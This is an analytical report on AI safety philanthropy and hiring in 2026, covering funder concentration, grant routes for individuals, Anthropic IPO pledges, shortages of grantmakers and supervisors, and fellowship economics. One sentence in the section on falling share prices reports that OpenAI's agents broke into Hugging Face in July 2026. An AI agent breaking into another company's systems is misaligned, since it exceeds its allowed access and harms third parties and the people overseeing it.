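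In the bulletin's forecast for 2026, Coefficient's share falls to 54%. This drop overstates how much funding is diversifying, because some of the new money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna already supplies most of Coefficient's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which used to distribute only money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $34 million in grants in 2025 and $63 million in its 2026 main round. Tallinn is paying for $34.1 million of the 2026 amount and Moskovitz for the other $29.0 million, so Moskovitz accounts for nearly all of the growth. He also offered about $5 million to the first Lightcone Commons round. If the OpenAI Foundation made no safety grants this year and everyone else kept to plan, Coefficient and Moskovitz together would supply about 65% of the total.

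### What the FTX collapse did to grantees

The field has suddenly lost a large donor once, when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the FTX Future Fund collapsed. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, an aggregator page and not a strong source, puts the fund's grants at $132 million, including about $32 million for AI safety. The *Genealogy* gives $18.7 million for AI safety. The $32 million may include grants that FTX promised but never paid, or may reflect a wider definition of safety.

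When a donor goes bankrupt, its grantees lose any unpaid instalments, and a researcher who quit a job for a promised grant is left with neither. The donor's creditors can also try to recover money it gave away shortly before the bankruptcy. Repaying a grant, as some of FTX's grantees had to, is especially hard for someone who has already spent it on living costs.

The collapse also slowed grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, though it had nothing to do with FTX. Open Philanthropy had lost all three of the people who handled its technical safety grants in 2021, and a new grantmaker took over the work in October 2022. In *New roles on my team*, the grantmaker recalls moving almost at once to full-time work on bailout grants for people FTX had funded, and returning to a more normal programme only in late January 2023. For about three months, the field's largest surviving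 funder had little time for new technical proposals, including those from applicants FTX had never funded.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, is quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. He thinks people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, learned from those years not to rely too heavily on any one funder. AI safety organisations may have learned this too, but few could have acted on it, because one funder supplied about 70% of the private money in 2025.

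### Applying as an individual

Until 2024, the obvious place for an individual to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund, which made 100 to 200 grants a year. In 2025 it made 20, worth $1.2 million. It closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left, three times what it had given away in 2025. Its outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee and had not published any grants by 1 November.

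Coefficient closed its call for career transition grants in September and handed the programme to BlueDot, along with funding for it. BlueDot had made almost no grants before 2026. By 1 November it had made 1,276, worth $9.15 million.

The total of 1,276 grants overstates how far BlueDot replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, because 1,181 were Rapid Grants, which average about $3,000 and pay for things such as travel, an event or a small project. The other 95 were career transition grants, which average about $59,500, can support someone for months and account for 62% of the money. BlueDot made those 95 grants in the six months or so after it launched the programme in May, which is about the pace of the Long-Term Future Fund in its better years. An applicant in 2025, when the old fund had nearly stopped and BlueDot had barely started, would have had far fewer funding options.

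The table gives the main routes listed in the bulletin.

| Route | Size of grant | Time to decision | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | 1,181 grants |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | usually $20,000 to $200,000 | 12 days on average | 95 grants |
| Manifund | up to $500,000 | can be days | about 167 projects in 2026 |
| Transformative AI Fund | usually $10,000 to $150,000 | 6–8 weeks, longer at present | none yet |
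| Lightcone Commons | no range given | about 2 months planned for the first round | none yet |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unpublished | first reply within 21 days | none yet for the new fund |
| grantmaking.ai (closed in July 2026) | $30,303 on average | no figure | 33 of 581 applications funded |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | $16,500 on average | no figure | 8 of more than 100 funded |

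Only the last two rows include the number of applicants, which is needed to calculate the odds of success. At grantmaking.ai, a Manifund project that gave away $1 million from one donor, 5.7% of applications succeeded. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, accepted fewer than 8%. The bulletin doesn't give the number of applications to BlueDot, so BlueDot's 1,276 grants could reflect a high acceptance rate or a very large number of applicants.

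The grantmaking.ai figures also offer some evidence about rejected applicants, which most rounds don't. Reviewers screened out 143 applications and endorsed 91. Only 33 won money, so at least 58 projects that a reviewer endorsed got nothing. At the average grant size, funding them would have cost another $1.8 million. A larger budget in this round would therefore have paid for more work that reviewers liked, though an endorsement doesn't prove that a project would have succeeded, and some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere.

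The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, a faster award that one of about 40 people can approve from a personal budget. Winning a Speculation Grant guarantees an applicant a place in the main round, so the figure mostly describes people who had already won one and doesn't measure the share of all applicants who get money.

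If someone applies on 1 December 2026 for $45,000 to spend six months on safety research, BlueDot would, on average, answer by 13 December. The Transformative AI Fund would answer between 12 and 26 January by its stated response time, but it warns applicants that it is currently slower. The applicant would have missed the second Lightcone Commons round, which closes in mid-December but stops taking applications three weeks earlier. Coefficient would refer the applicant to BlueDot. Of the many funders, the applicant can therefore expect only BlueDot to decide quickly on a grant of that size, unless someone on Manifund likes the proposal enough to fund it.

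Applying to several funders helps less than it would if they made their decisions independently. If they did, an applicant with a 6% chance at each of four funders would have a 1 − 0.94⁴ = 22% chance of at least one grant. But some funders share staff. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and is one of the fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons, and Caleb Parikh advises the fund and also evaluates for Lightcone Commons. An applicant who fails to convince them at one may well fail at the other, and funders who don't share staff often share opinions about what makes a good project.

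Some of the newer funds exclude independent researchers. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has committed $5 million to safety research but pays it only to institutions in the United States and Britain. AI Forge, an American government programme, takes proposals from universities in the United States. Halcyon Futures, which helps people start new organisations, offers career transition grants of up to $500,000 but gives only an email address for applications.

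### Why the money doesn't reach more people

In the bulletin's table, six funders accept general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total. The first two give largely to organisations or in rounds. The other four expect to give $33 million, just under 2% of the total. Coefficient also runs open calls on particular subjects. Most of the remaining money goes to people and organisations that the funders found for themselves.

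Funders mostly explain this by a shortage of staff. The thirteen in the table have about 140 full-time equivalents working on AI safety, including people in operations and communications, which is $13 million of expected giving per full-time equivalent. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient closed an open call so that its staff had time to fill gaps for which it had received no good applications. They had to work out what was missing and then recruit people to do it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than other grantmaking. Earlier, in 2025, Open Philanthropy warned applicants to another call that it might have to stop taking submissions if it couldn't evaluate them all.

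A shortage of staff leads grantmakers to favour large grants. Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million. To spend $1 billion, it would need to make about 570 grants of that size, or nearly 17,000 the size of BlueDot's average career transition grant. The single grant to Resolution was worth as much as 2,700 career transition grants. A large grant needs more investigation than a small one, but not thousands of times more, so a busy grantmaker trying to spend a billion dollars well will usually favour organisations. Individuals then depend on one of those organisations to hire them, or on a specialist such as BlueDot to divide the money into smaller grants.

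More grantmakers might also find projects that nobody is looking for now. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, by a member of Coefficient's team, describes a colleague who knew more than the rest of the team about interpretability and theory. He funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. If that is typical, another specialist would bring new people into the field as well as speed up the queue. But this is one grantmaker's view of a colleague, and nobody can observe what those researchers would have done without the grants.

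People who say the field needs more grantmakers are often trying to hire them. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* makes the same case, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is funded largely by grants. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agrees that a lack of staff held back its technical grants for a year or two. But when the team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent projects were ready for funding. His comment predates Coefficient's recent expansion, so the supply of good projects may have improved. If it hasn't, doubling the number of grantmakers would speed up decisions without doubling the amount of good research.

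Even a funder with staff and good applications can be late. Schmidt Sciences ran three calls for safety research in 2026 and promised decisions on two of them by the end of summer, but by 1 November it had announced no winners. Lightcone Commons expected its first recommendations around 23 October. A week later it had published none, although at least one applicant had heard that it would get money. In September the head of the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds admitted that the 2026 process had caused delays and that some applications that evaluators recommended had not gone forward.

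A published recommendation can also be withdrawn before any money is paid. In October the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew one days after announcing it, because the fund objected to the researcher's public statements. Anyone planning to resign is safer waiting until the money is in the bank, or at least until an agreement is signed.

### Donations from AI company shareholders

Far more money may be coming. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives the price as $83 a share, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. Anthropic and its shareholders had already promised a large part of this to charity or public benefit:

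- Founders: the seven of them have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL.
- Company fund: the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund received 5% of the shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 a share.
- Employees: they may have pledged about $23 billion, and the company may add $53 billion to match it. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* takes these estimates, and the value of the fund, from TechCrunch.

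The fund and the earlier pledges total $268 billion. As a rough check, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the two make up about 20% of its shares, which would be worth $300 billion at a company valuation of $1.5 trillion. Either figure is about 500 times what the bulletin's funders gave in 2025.

Only part of this money will go to AI safety. The founders and employees choose their own causes, and charities that work on poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the money too. The company fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. That projection assumed that both Anthropic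 and OpenAI would list, and OpenAI has not yet done so. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has a similar forecast of at least $37 billion a year for all causes. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI safety had received less than $5 billion from philanthropy in its entire history up to mid-2026, and thinks it could receive that much every year if Ransohoff is right. This in effect assumes that safety would get about an eighth of the total.

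Some employees have already donated. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports, citing the company's prospectus, that Anthropic spent $2 billion to match shares that employees gave to charity in August 2026. Anthropic matches newer employees' gifts one for one and longer-serving employees' gifts three for one, so the employees' own gifts must have been worth between $670 million and $2 billion, more than the bulletin's total for 2025. Again, this covers all causes, and much of the money may sit in donor-advised funds, which can hold it for years before the donor recommends grants.

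The rest will take time, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI opened a round of share donations in November 2025, about 18 months late, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Donors also may not keep their pledges. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by KSL, that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". If today's grantmakers struggle to place $1.85 billion, several billion more a year will overwhelm them unless many more people learn to do the job.

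### If AI share prices fall

The pledges are in shares, so their value changes daily. The table shows the value of the founders' pledge at different share prices, keeping the number of shares fixed. The prices come from Protos, WGCU and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*.

| Anthropic share price | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|
| $25.91 (funding round, February 2026) | $35B |
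| $83.00 (IPO price) | $112B |
| $111.50 (first trade, 19 November) | $150B |
| $97.17 (close on the first day) | $131B |
| $81.91 (close on 24 November) | $111B |

Between the first trade and the close five days later, the pledge lost about $40 billion on paper, about 70 times the bulletin's total for 2025. The loss matters less for safety research than its size suggests. If the founders gave a tenth of the pledge to AI safety, spread over ten years, that would be $1.1 billion a year at the IPO price. At the February price, which is more than two thirds lower, it would still be about $350 million a year, roughly what Coefficient committed in 2025.

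Organisations that plan around the higher figure are at risk. One that hires 50 people because it expects a share of $1.1 billion, and then gets a third of what it expected, has to dismiss most of them. Such organisations would be better off than the FTX grantees in one respect, because a fall in a share price gives nobody a claim on grants that a charity has already paid.

Stan argues that if more of the field's funding comes from AI shares, independent scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with those companies' market value. Redwood Research, which does some of this scrutiny, gets its money largely from Coefficient. OpenAI brought it in as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. By default, Coefficient and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation give any stake they acquire by investing in for-profit AI companies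 to the Against Malaria Foundation. This protects Coefficient's independence, but the field would still be exposed to a fall in the value of other people's shares.

A serious AI accident could cause such a fall just when governments most wanted outside researchers to find out what had gone wrong. Donors can reduce the risk to their grantees by selling pledged shares early and paying grants several years in advance, rather than holding the shares in the hope of a higher price and making grants a year at a time.

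## Telling a shortage of money from a shortage of jobs or supervisors

The money that AI company shareholders have promised will pay for more safety research only if there are capable people to do it and supervisors with time for them. People in the field have long disagreed about whether there are, and the usual answer has changed at least twice since 2022.

### Five signals and how they mislead

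| Signal | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals go unfunded | Money is short | The funder may have no staff to read them, or may be saving for better ones |
| Vacancies stay open for months | Suitable people are short | The pay may be too low, or the hiring process too slow |
| Employers turn away qualified applicants | Jobs or supervisors are short | A good CV may hide weak skills, and one person who applies for 30 posts looks like 30 people |
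| Pay rises | Employers are competing for scarce people | Pay may be rising across the whole AI industry, or new recruits may be more senior than the old ones |
| Mentors have no time for more juniors | Supervision is short | Their employers may give them other duties that somebody else could do |

Combinations of signals are more useful than any single signal. If an organisation has an empty post, the money to fill it and hundreds of applicants, either the right people aren't applying or the organisation can't recognise them.

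In AI safety, it is common for organisations to have many applicants and still struggle to fill posts. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and people who work on recruitment. One organisation had 670 applications for one special-projects post, yet interviewees also described posts that stayed open for months. One leader said that a hiring round routinely produced at least 20 candidates who looked ready for the next stage, but they were not necessarily ready for the job, so this is weaker evidence of wasted talent than it sounds. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly on trial work.

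Pay could help to tell these shortages apart, but the evidence is limited. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* mentions that salaries at AI safety organisations have risen and are often good for the non-profit sector. A general rise can't show which people are scarce. To find out, one would have to compare managers' pay with junior researchers' pay over the same years.

A funder considering one organisation can ask what it would do with another $500,000. The organisation is short of money if it names two people it has already interviewed and would hire tomorrow, but not if it would advertise again for the research lead it failed to find last year.

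### How the verdict changed

For several years before 2023, alignment grantmakers generally said they had more money than good projects to fund. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, John Wentworth (2023) reported that this had reversed within a month or two. He was living on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and had heard that the fund could no longer afford all the grants it wanted to make and that a recent round called Lightspeed had received far more promising applications than it could fund. He concluded that donors who had held back should now give, and that grants for training newcomers made much less sense than before.

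Wentworth warned that he was only passing on casual conversations. In reply, someone from the Long-Term Future Fund and people from two research non-profits confirmed that their organizations could use more money, though fundraisers would probably say this in most years. Another reader blamed FTX, whose easy money had drawn new people and projects into the field. When the money disappeared, most of the people were still there and looking for grants.

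Several readers thought Wentworth had the wrong diagnosis. One had asked staff at Open Philanthropy, who said they lacked qualified people to assess grants. Another found that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. On these figures, money could be scarce for individuals and small projects while an established organisation had little trouble getting a million dollars. But Open Philanthropy also raised its standards after FTX collapsed, and said it did so because the field had less money. It would have had no reason to do that if staff time had been its only limit.

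In the same discussion, one participant argued that much more money could do harm. If a government put $100 billion into alignment, he wrote, people with nominally relevant projects would soon outnumber everyone else and decide what counted as good work. Cancer research makes progress despite this problem because clinical trials eventually expose treatments that fail, but alignment has no equally clear test. His opponent replied that even wasteful cancer research achieves more than 300 perfectly coordinated people could, and that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, so it was far from the point where more money stops helping. The opponent has the better case for the sums available in 2023, but the warning looks more relevant now that donors expect to give billions.

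Experienced people, as well as money, were already scarce in the months after the FTX collapse. Some researchers complained that training programmes were producing more juniors than organisations could absorb, and that only senior researchers could found new organisations to employ them. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a MATS report from 2024, used 31 interviews to sort the people employers wanted into three types. Iterators run experiments within an existing line of research, Connectors create new lines of research, and Amplifiers manage and communicate. AI companies wanted experienced Iterators. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators but asked for less experience. Those with 10 to 30 staff gave priority to both Iterators and Amplifiers.

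By 2026, employers complained mostly about a lack of senior candidates. 80,000 Hours and a grantmaker each surveyed AI safety organisations, and according to 80,000 Hours, both surveys found that posts in senior management and operations were the hardest to fill.

### Whether money is still short

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving's recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, started a public dispute about whether a shortage of grantmakers was holding back spending. Coefficient Giving warned that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A reader who sometimes evaluates applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund couldn't see how this was possible. He named five organisations that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use, including MATS and METR, which measures what AI models can do.

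The post's author wouldn't discuss particular organisations but gave reasons why a good one might still need money:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient, and other donors have less to give.
- Its additional projects would do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- Coefficient funded it recently and can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a larger grant, and no one is free to do so.

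More grantmakers would help with the last two, but they wouldn't help an organisation that is looking for a different donor. A project that falls below Coefficient's standard is short of money in the ordinary sense, because a less demanding funder could pay for it and get some useful research. Coefficient may be right to choose to save its money for something better.

Another reader questioned whether the field should want more grantmakers. The reader suggested that if there is so much money for each person able to use it, perhaps some grantmakers should become researchers or start organisations. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that much of the job is bringing new people into the field.

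Whether money is the limit depends on who is asking for it. A well-known organisation that Coefficient likes can probably raise as much as it can spend, but someone with a small project may still find nobody to fund it. Reviewers at grantmaking.ai endorsed at least 58 such people but could not fund them.

### How many fellows compete for each post

Fellowships are now the normal way into technical safety research. They place people with a mentor for some months and usually pay a stipend. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. One programme estimated its own acceptance rate at 3.5%, which gave *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* its title. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

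Acceptance rates exaggerate how many people miss out, because the same people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten programmes, and each programme has 30 places. Each programme accepts 3% of its applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 300 of the 1,000 people (30%) get in somewhere.

Many programmes admit fewer fellows than they have room for. A programme with empty places and thousands of applications is unlikely to be short of money for stipends. Its mentors may have found too few applicants they wanted, or its staff may have missed good ones. Reading 4,000 applications at five minutes each takes 333 hours, and even careful assessment predicts later performance only moderately well.

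Organisers expect 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026, though the estimate has no published breakdown. MATS takes about 120 fellows per cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and has announced a move to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026). That would make about 360 fellows in a full year, or 14 to 18% of the estimate.

McAleese's count gives a rough idea of how many new jobs there are for fellows. If the 604 technical FTEs grow by 21% in a year, that creates 604 × 0.21 = 127 jobs, or one for every 16 to 20 fellows. This ratio is sensitive to the assumptions, which the table changes one at a time, keeping each earlier change. The 10% turnover and the 1.5 programmes per person are illustrations, not measurements.

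| Assumption | Posts in a year | People per post |
|---|---|---|
| 604 FTEs growing at 21% | 127 | 16–20 |
| True workforce is twice as large | 254 | 8–10 |
| 10% of researchers also leave and need replacing | 375 | 5–7 |
| Each person attends 1.5 programmes in the year | 375 | about 4 |

Some fellows attend more than one programme, and one count of past fellows found 13 who had moved directly between MATS and another programme called SPAR. Some fellows also work on governance and never wanted a technical post. If they make up 500 of the total, the first row falls to between 12 and 16 people per post. Others go on to a doctorate, or to a university or company job that McAleese didn't count. But this calculation leaves out the experienced engineers and new PhDs who compete with fellows but never took a fellowship.

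Hiring plans suggest that 127 is too low. MATS's *Recruiting Lead*, a job advertisement, mentions a plan to fill more than 40 full-time posts in a year and double the organisation's size. That is nearly a third of 127 at one employer, although many of the posts are for people who run programmes rather than researchers. 80,000 Hours knows of a non-profit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80, but this could well be MATS, so adding the two together risks counting the same posts twice.

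MATS says that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If 2026 fellows across all programmes did equally well, between 1,600 and 2,000 of them would need jobs in a field with perhaps 600 to 1,200 technical researchers. Unless the workforce is growing much faster than 21%, many of them will not find the work they trained for. That seems the more likely outcome, though perhaps not for fellows at the best-known programmes.

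Even a reliable ratio of fellows to posts couldn't show why there are too few posts. A shortage of either salary money or supervisors could, on its own, leave ten fellows for every post.

### Why organisations want senior people

In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. He found that a lack of supervisors was the main constraint on technical organisations, even those with funding. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so organisations look for people who need hardly any guidance, usually people who are already senior.

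An organisation that can't spare time for training can't risk many hiring mistakes, so it gives most weight to whether someone it trusts has worked with the candidate. Employers give university references little weight because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships help partly by giving a newcomer a mentor whose opinion employers respect. Some employers said that three months was still too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision.

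Advertised jobs fit this account. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected the 69 posts that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Most of the rest gave no sign of seniority, so some may have been open to juniors. The sample is also small, and employers fill many senior posts without advertising them.

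Teichman found exceptions among larger organisations, some of which had people with time to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal limits on staff numbers. Donors and training programmes can do little about those limits. He gives no figures for how common each problem was, and MATS chose whom to interview. MATS also raises money for training, but stressing that employers have no time for juniors would do little to advertise its services.

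Supervision doesn't always require a great scientist. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes a shortage of research managers, who plan projects, set goals and help researchers when they get stuck. These managers need some familiarity with the research, but a former project manager or executive coach can do the job well. Few people apply because most people who care about AI safety want to do research themselves.

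In the first section's example, one supervisor had time for two juniors. If a research manager took over half the work of guiding each junior, the supervisor could guide four. An operations director can also help an organisation grow, since a research organisation without one may struggle to hire anybody else. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers.

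### Whether employers cause part of the shortage

*Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* attributes the difficulty to how effective altruism organisations recruit. They say they urgently need managers but look mainly for people who already know the movement and its literature. Ordinary companies approach good managers directly and expect them to learn the subject after they start. Someone running a department elsewhere has no time for a six-week course and won't compete with 200 applicants. The post still favours testing whether candidates care about the mission.

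*New talent is coming to AI safety* describes a senior professional who went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Some organisations openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking the wrong hire. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health reported repeatedly hearing that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety work. Most of the professionals interviewed had come forward after reading an earlier article about the difficulty of entering the field, so their experiences were probably worse than average.

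Employers have reasons to prefer insiders. A chief operating officer has to decide on priorities and sometimes stand in for the director, which 80,000 Hours argues is hard for someone who doesn't understand why the organisation exists. Small teams also have little time to explain it. The argument is weaker for payroll or IT, where 80,000 Hours expects employers to require less of this understanding. Organisations could test whether the preference is justified for managers by comparing outsiders and insiders a year after hiring them. If outsiders do as well after a few months of reading, the employers' preference is largely causing the shortage.

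The shortage of supervisors may also be partly a shortage of money. 80,000 Hours tells experienced managers that they may earn more elsewhere, so better pay might persuade some of them to leave ordinary companies for AI safety.

### Hiring researchers from IT consultancies

Another way to use money is to hire people who don't want a career in AI safety. IT consultancies employ millions of people and already sell their time by the hour or by the project. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many of these people could do machine-learning research. Coefficient Giving paid for the study.

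The team searched business databases, the web and the affiliations on research papers between June and August 2025. It screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning consulting, with 3.27 million employees in total. Two people rated 585 LinkedIn CVs by hand, and the team used the ratings to test keyword filters and AI models that could classify the rest. It combined the results in a statistical model to estimate how many capable researchers each firm had.

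The central estimate was 1,121 people (80% interval: 252 to 3,165), nearly twice McAleese's 604 but only about one in 2,900 of the firms' employees. The team was reasonably confident that 81 of the firms had at least one such person, and these firms accounted for 890 of the 1,121. It found none at 126 firms.

Finding so few people among so many is difficult even with a good test. The final classifier recognised 79% of the capable researchers in the hand-rated sample and correctly rejected 92.6% of everybody else. Applied directly to the whole workforce, it would give:

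- capable people it finds: 1,121 × 0.79 = about 890
- others it picks by mistake: 3.27 million × 0.074 = about 242,000

Only about one in 270 of the people picked would be capable. The team's model allows for such errors, but the estimate then depends heavily on the assumed share of capable people. The same method produced an estimate of nine machine-learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which is absurdly low. The team attributes this to using assumptions suited to consultancies and to lacking AI ratings of individual CVs. The method can evidently be wrong by a large factor when its assumptions don't fit.

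A practical trial gives better evidence that some firms can do the work. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, more than half of them from outside the group of 403. Twenty applied and eight took part. Each had three days to take an existing method for making an AI model forget selected knowledge, extend it to work in stages, and add it to the researchers' code for testing models. Three firms scored above 90% and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional one, and three failed.

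Five out of eight is a good result for firms that don't specialise in safety. But the eight had volunteered and passed an initial selection, so we can't apply the result to consultancies in general. The team also had no comparison group of academic or company researchers. Prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, or $81,000 to $630,000 per person for a year of 1,800 hours, though two firms did the trial for free.

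In the trial, even the most capable firms wanted an outsider, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the goals and take responsibility for the direction of the research. A funder can therefore buy engineering from a consultancy but still has to find someone to direct it. Hiring a consultancy could be very useful to a senior researcher with a clear plan and a backlog of experiments, but it would not help an organisation whose juniors are waiting for somebody to tell them what to work on. Small consultancies also had little spare capacity, and large ones insisted on minimum contract sizes.

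### What happens when AI does some of the work

Schons and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with eight runs each. All 16 runs failed, scoring between 30 and 40%. Most agents wrote usable code and a coherent report, but few ran the forgetting procedure to the end, and none completed the final evaluation. Both models date from August 2025, and companies have since released far more capable ones, so the result is no longer a reason to think that consultants are safe from competition with AI agents. It is still a useful baseline for repeating the trial.

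Better AI agents could make it easier or harder for newcomers to enter AI safety research. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ryan Kidd of MATS discusses how coding agents are lowering the engineering skill a researcher needs. Someone with good ideas who programs slowly can now test more of them. But agents can also do much of the routine work that used to justify hiring a junior researcher.

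Most of Teichman's interviewees expected AI tools to put juniors at a disadvantage. Senior engineers got more from the tools because they could see when generated code was badly designed and tell the system how to fix it. Juniors tended to accept such code, which somebody then had to rewrite. In late 2025 the organisations still wanted Iterators most, but they expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors, who start new lines of research, would become more valuable within two years.

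The people making these forecasts had not yet seen the change happen, and MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 report held up, but the reasoning is plausible. Suppose a supervisor spends ten hours a week guiding two juniors with one project each. If an agent could do a similar project with two hours of checking a week, the supervisor could run five projects in the same ten hours and would have little reason to take on a junior. The team would do more research with fewer people, and its next limit might well be the cost of computing power. In that case, money would be the constraint again, even for an organisation that currently has plenty.

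If checking an agent's work took five hours, nothing would be gained, and this may be closer to the truth for research whose mistakes are hard to spot. Checking time matters more for hiring than how fast an agent writes code. An organisation could measure it by giving similar projects to juniors and to agents and recording how much of a senior researcher's time each project took.

Organisations that stop hiring juniors will also find it harder to get senior researchers later. People usually learn which research questions are worth asking by working for years with someone who already knows. Each organisation would do better in the short run if others did the training, because a junior may leave as soon as they become productive. A donor who cares about the whole field therefore has a reason to pay for junior posts that no single employer would fund, provided the grant also covers the supervisor's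 time.

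## Working out what it costs a person to enter

A newcomer to AI safety research usually spends several unpaid months studying the subject and applying to fellowships that reject nearly everybody, often after leaving a job or instead of starting one. Those who get in may have to move to Berkeley or London for about three months and then wait again for a permanent job. They have to pay for rent and food during each gap, and they lose the salary they could have earned in ordinary work.

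A person who resigns also loses their benefits. Most working-age Americans get health insurance through a job, so an engineer who quits has to buy it, possibly for a whole family. A British engineer keeps access to the National Health Service but, like the American, loses the employer's pension contributions. If the employer had been adding 5% to a salary of $200,000, eleven months away would cost about $9,000 in contributions, plus whatever that money would have earned by retirement.

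### What fellowships pay

Stipends have risen quickly. MATS, the largest of the well-known programmes, paid $15,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026, according to *Applying to MATS*. For the 12 weeks starting in January 2027 it will pay $19,200, 28% more, and it also covers housing, travel, an office, and weekday lunches and dinners, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Fellows may owe tax on the stipend in their home country.

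LASR Labs, a London programme in which teams of three or four write a research paper, raised its stipend even faster. It paid £11,000 for 13 weeks in summer 2026 and will pay £15,000 for the same period in early 2027. Pivotal's *AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow* (2025) advertised a third programme, also in London, that paid £6,000 to £8,000 for nine weeks. Anthropic's fellowship pays the most. In January 2026 it offered $3,850 a week in the United States or £2,310 a week in Britain for four months.

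| Programme | Length | Total stipend | Per week | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, early 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200 | $1,600 | Housing, travel, office, weekday meals |
| LASR Labs, early 2027 | 13 weeks | £15,000 | £1,154 | Food, office, flights |
| Pivotal, early 2026 | 9 weeks | £6,000–£8,000 | £667–£889 | Meals, help with travel and housing |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 4 months | about $67,000 or £40,000 | $3,850 or £2,310 | Shared workspace |

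The weekly figures understate what MATS offers, because a fellow who pays no rent in Berkeley can save much of the stipend. A LASR fellow who doesn't already live in London has to find a room there for three months and pay for it out of the £15,000.

Fellows also get computing power that someone studying alone would have to buy or do without. MATS (2026) offers fellows in technical research up to $16,000 worth of computing power a month, far more than it pays them for living expenses. A newcomer without a fellowship can study papers and run small experiments cheaply, but may struggle to produce the kind of result that would get them a fellowship.

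### A budget for the same route

Suppose three people take the same route through MATS. Each stops other work on the application deadline, 6 September, and studies until the fellowship starts on 19 January, about four and a half months later. They spend 12 weeks in Berkeley and then wait four months for a job.

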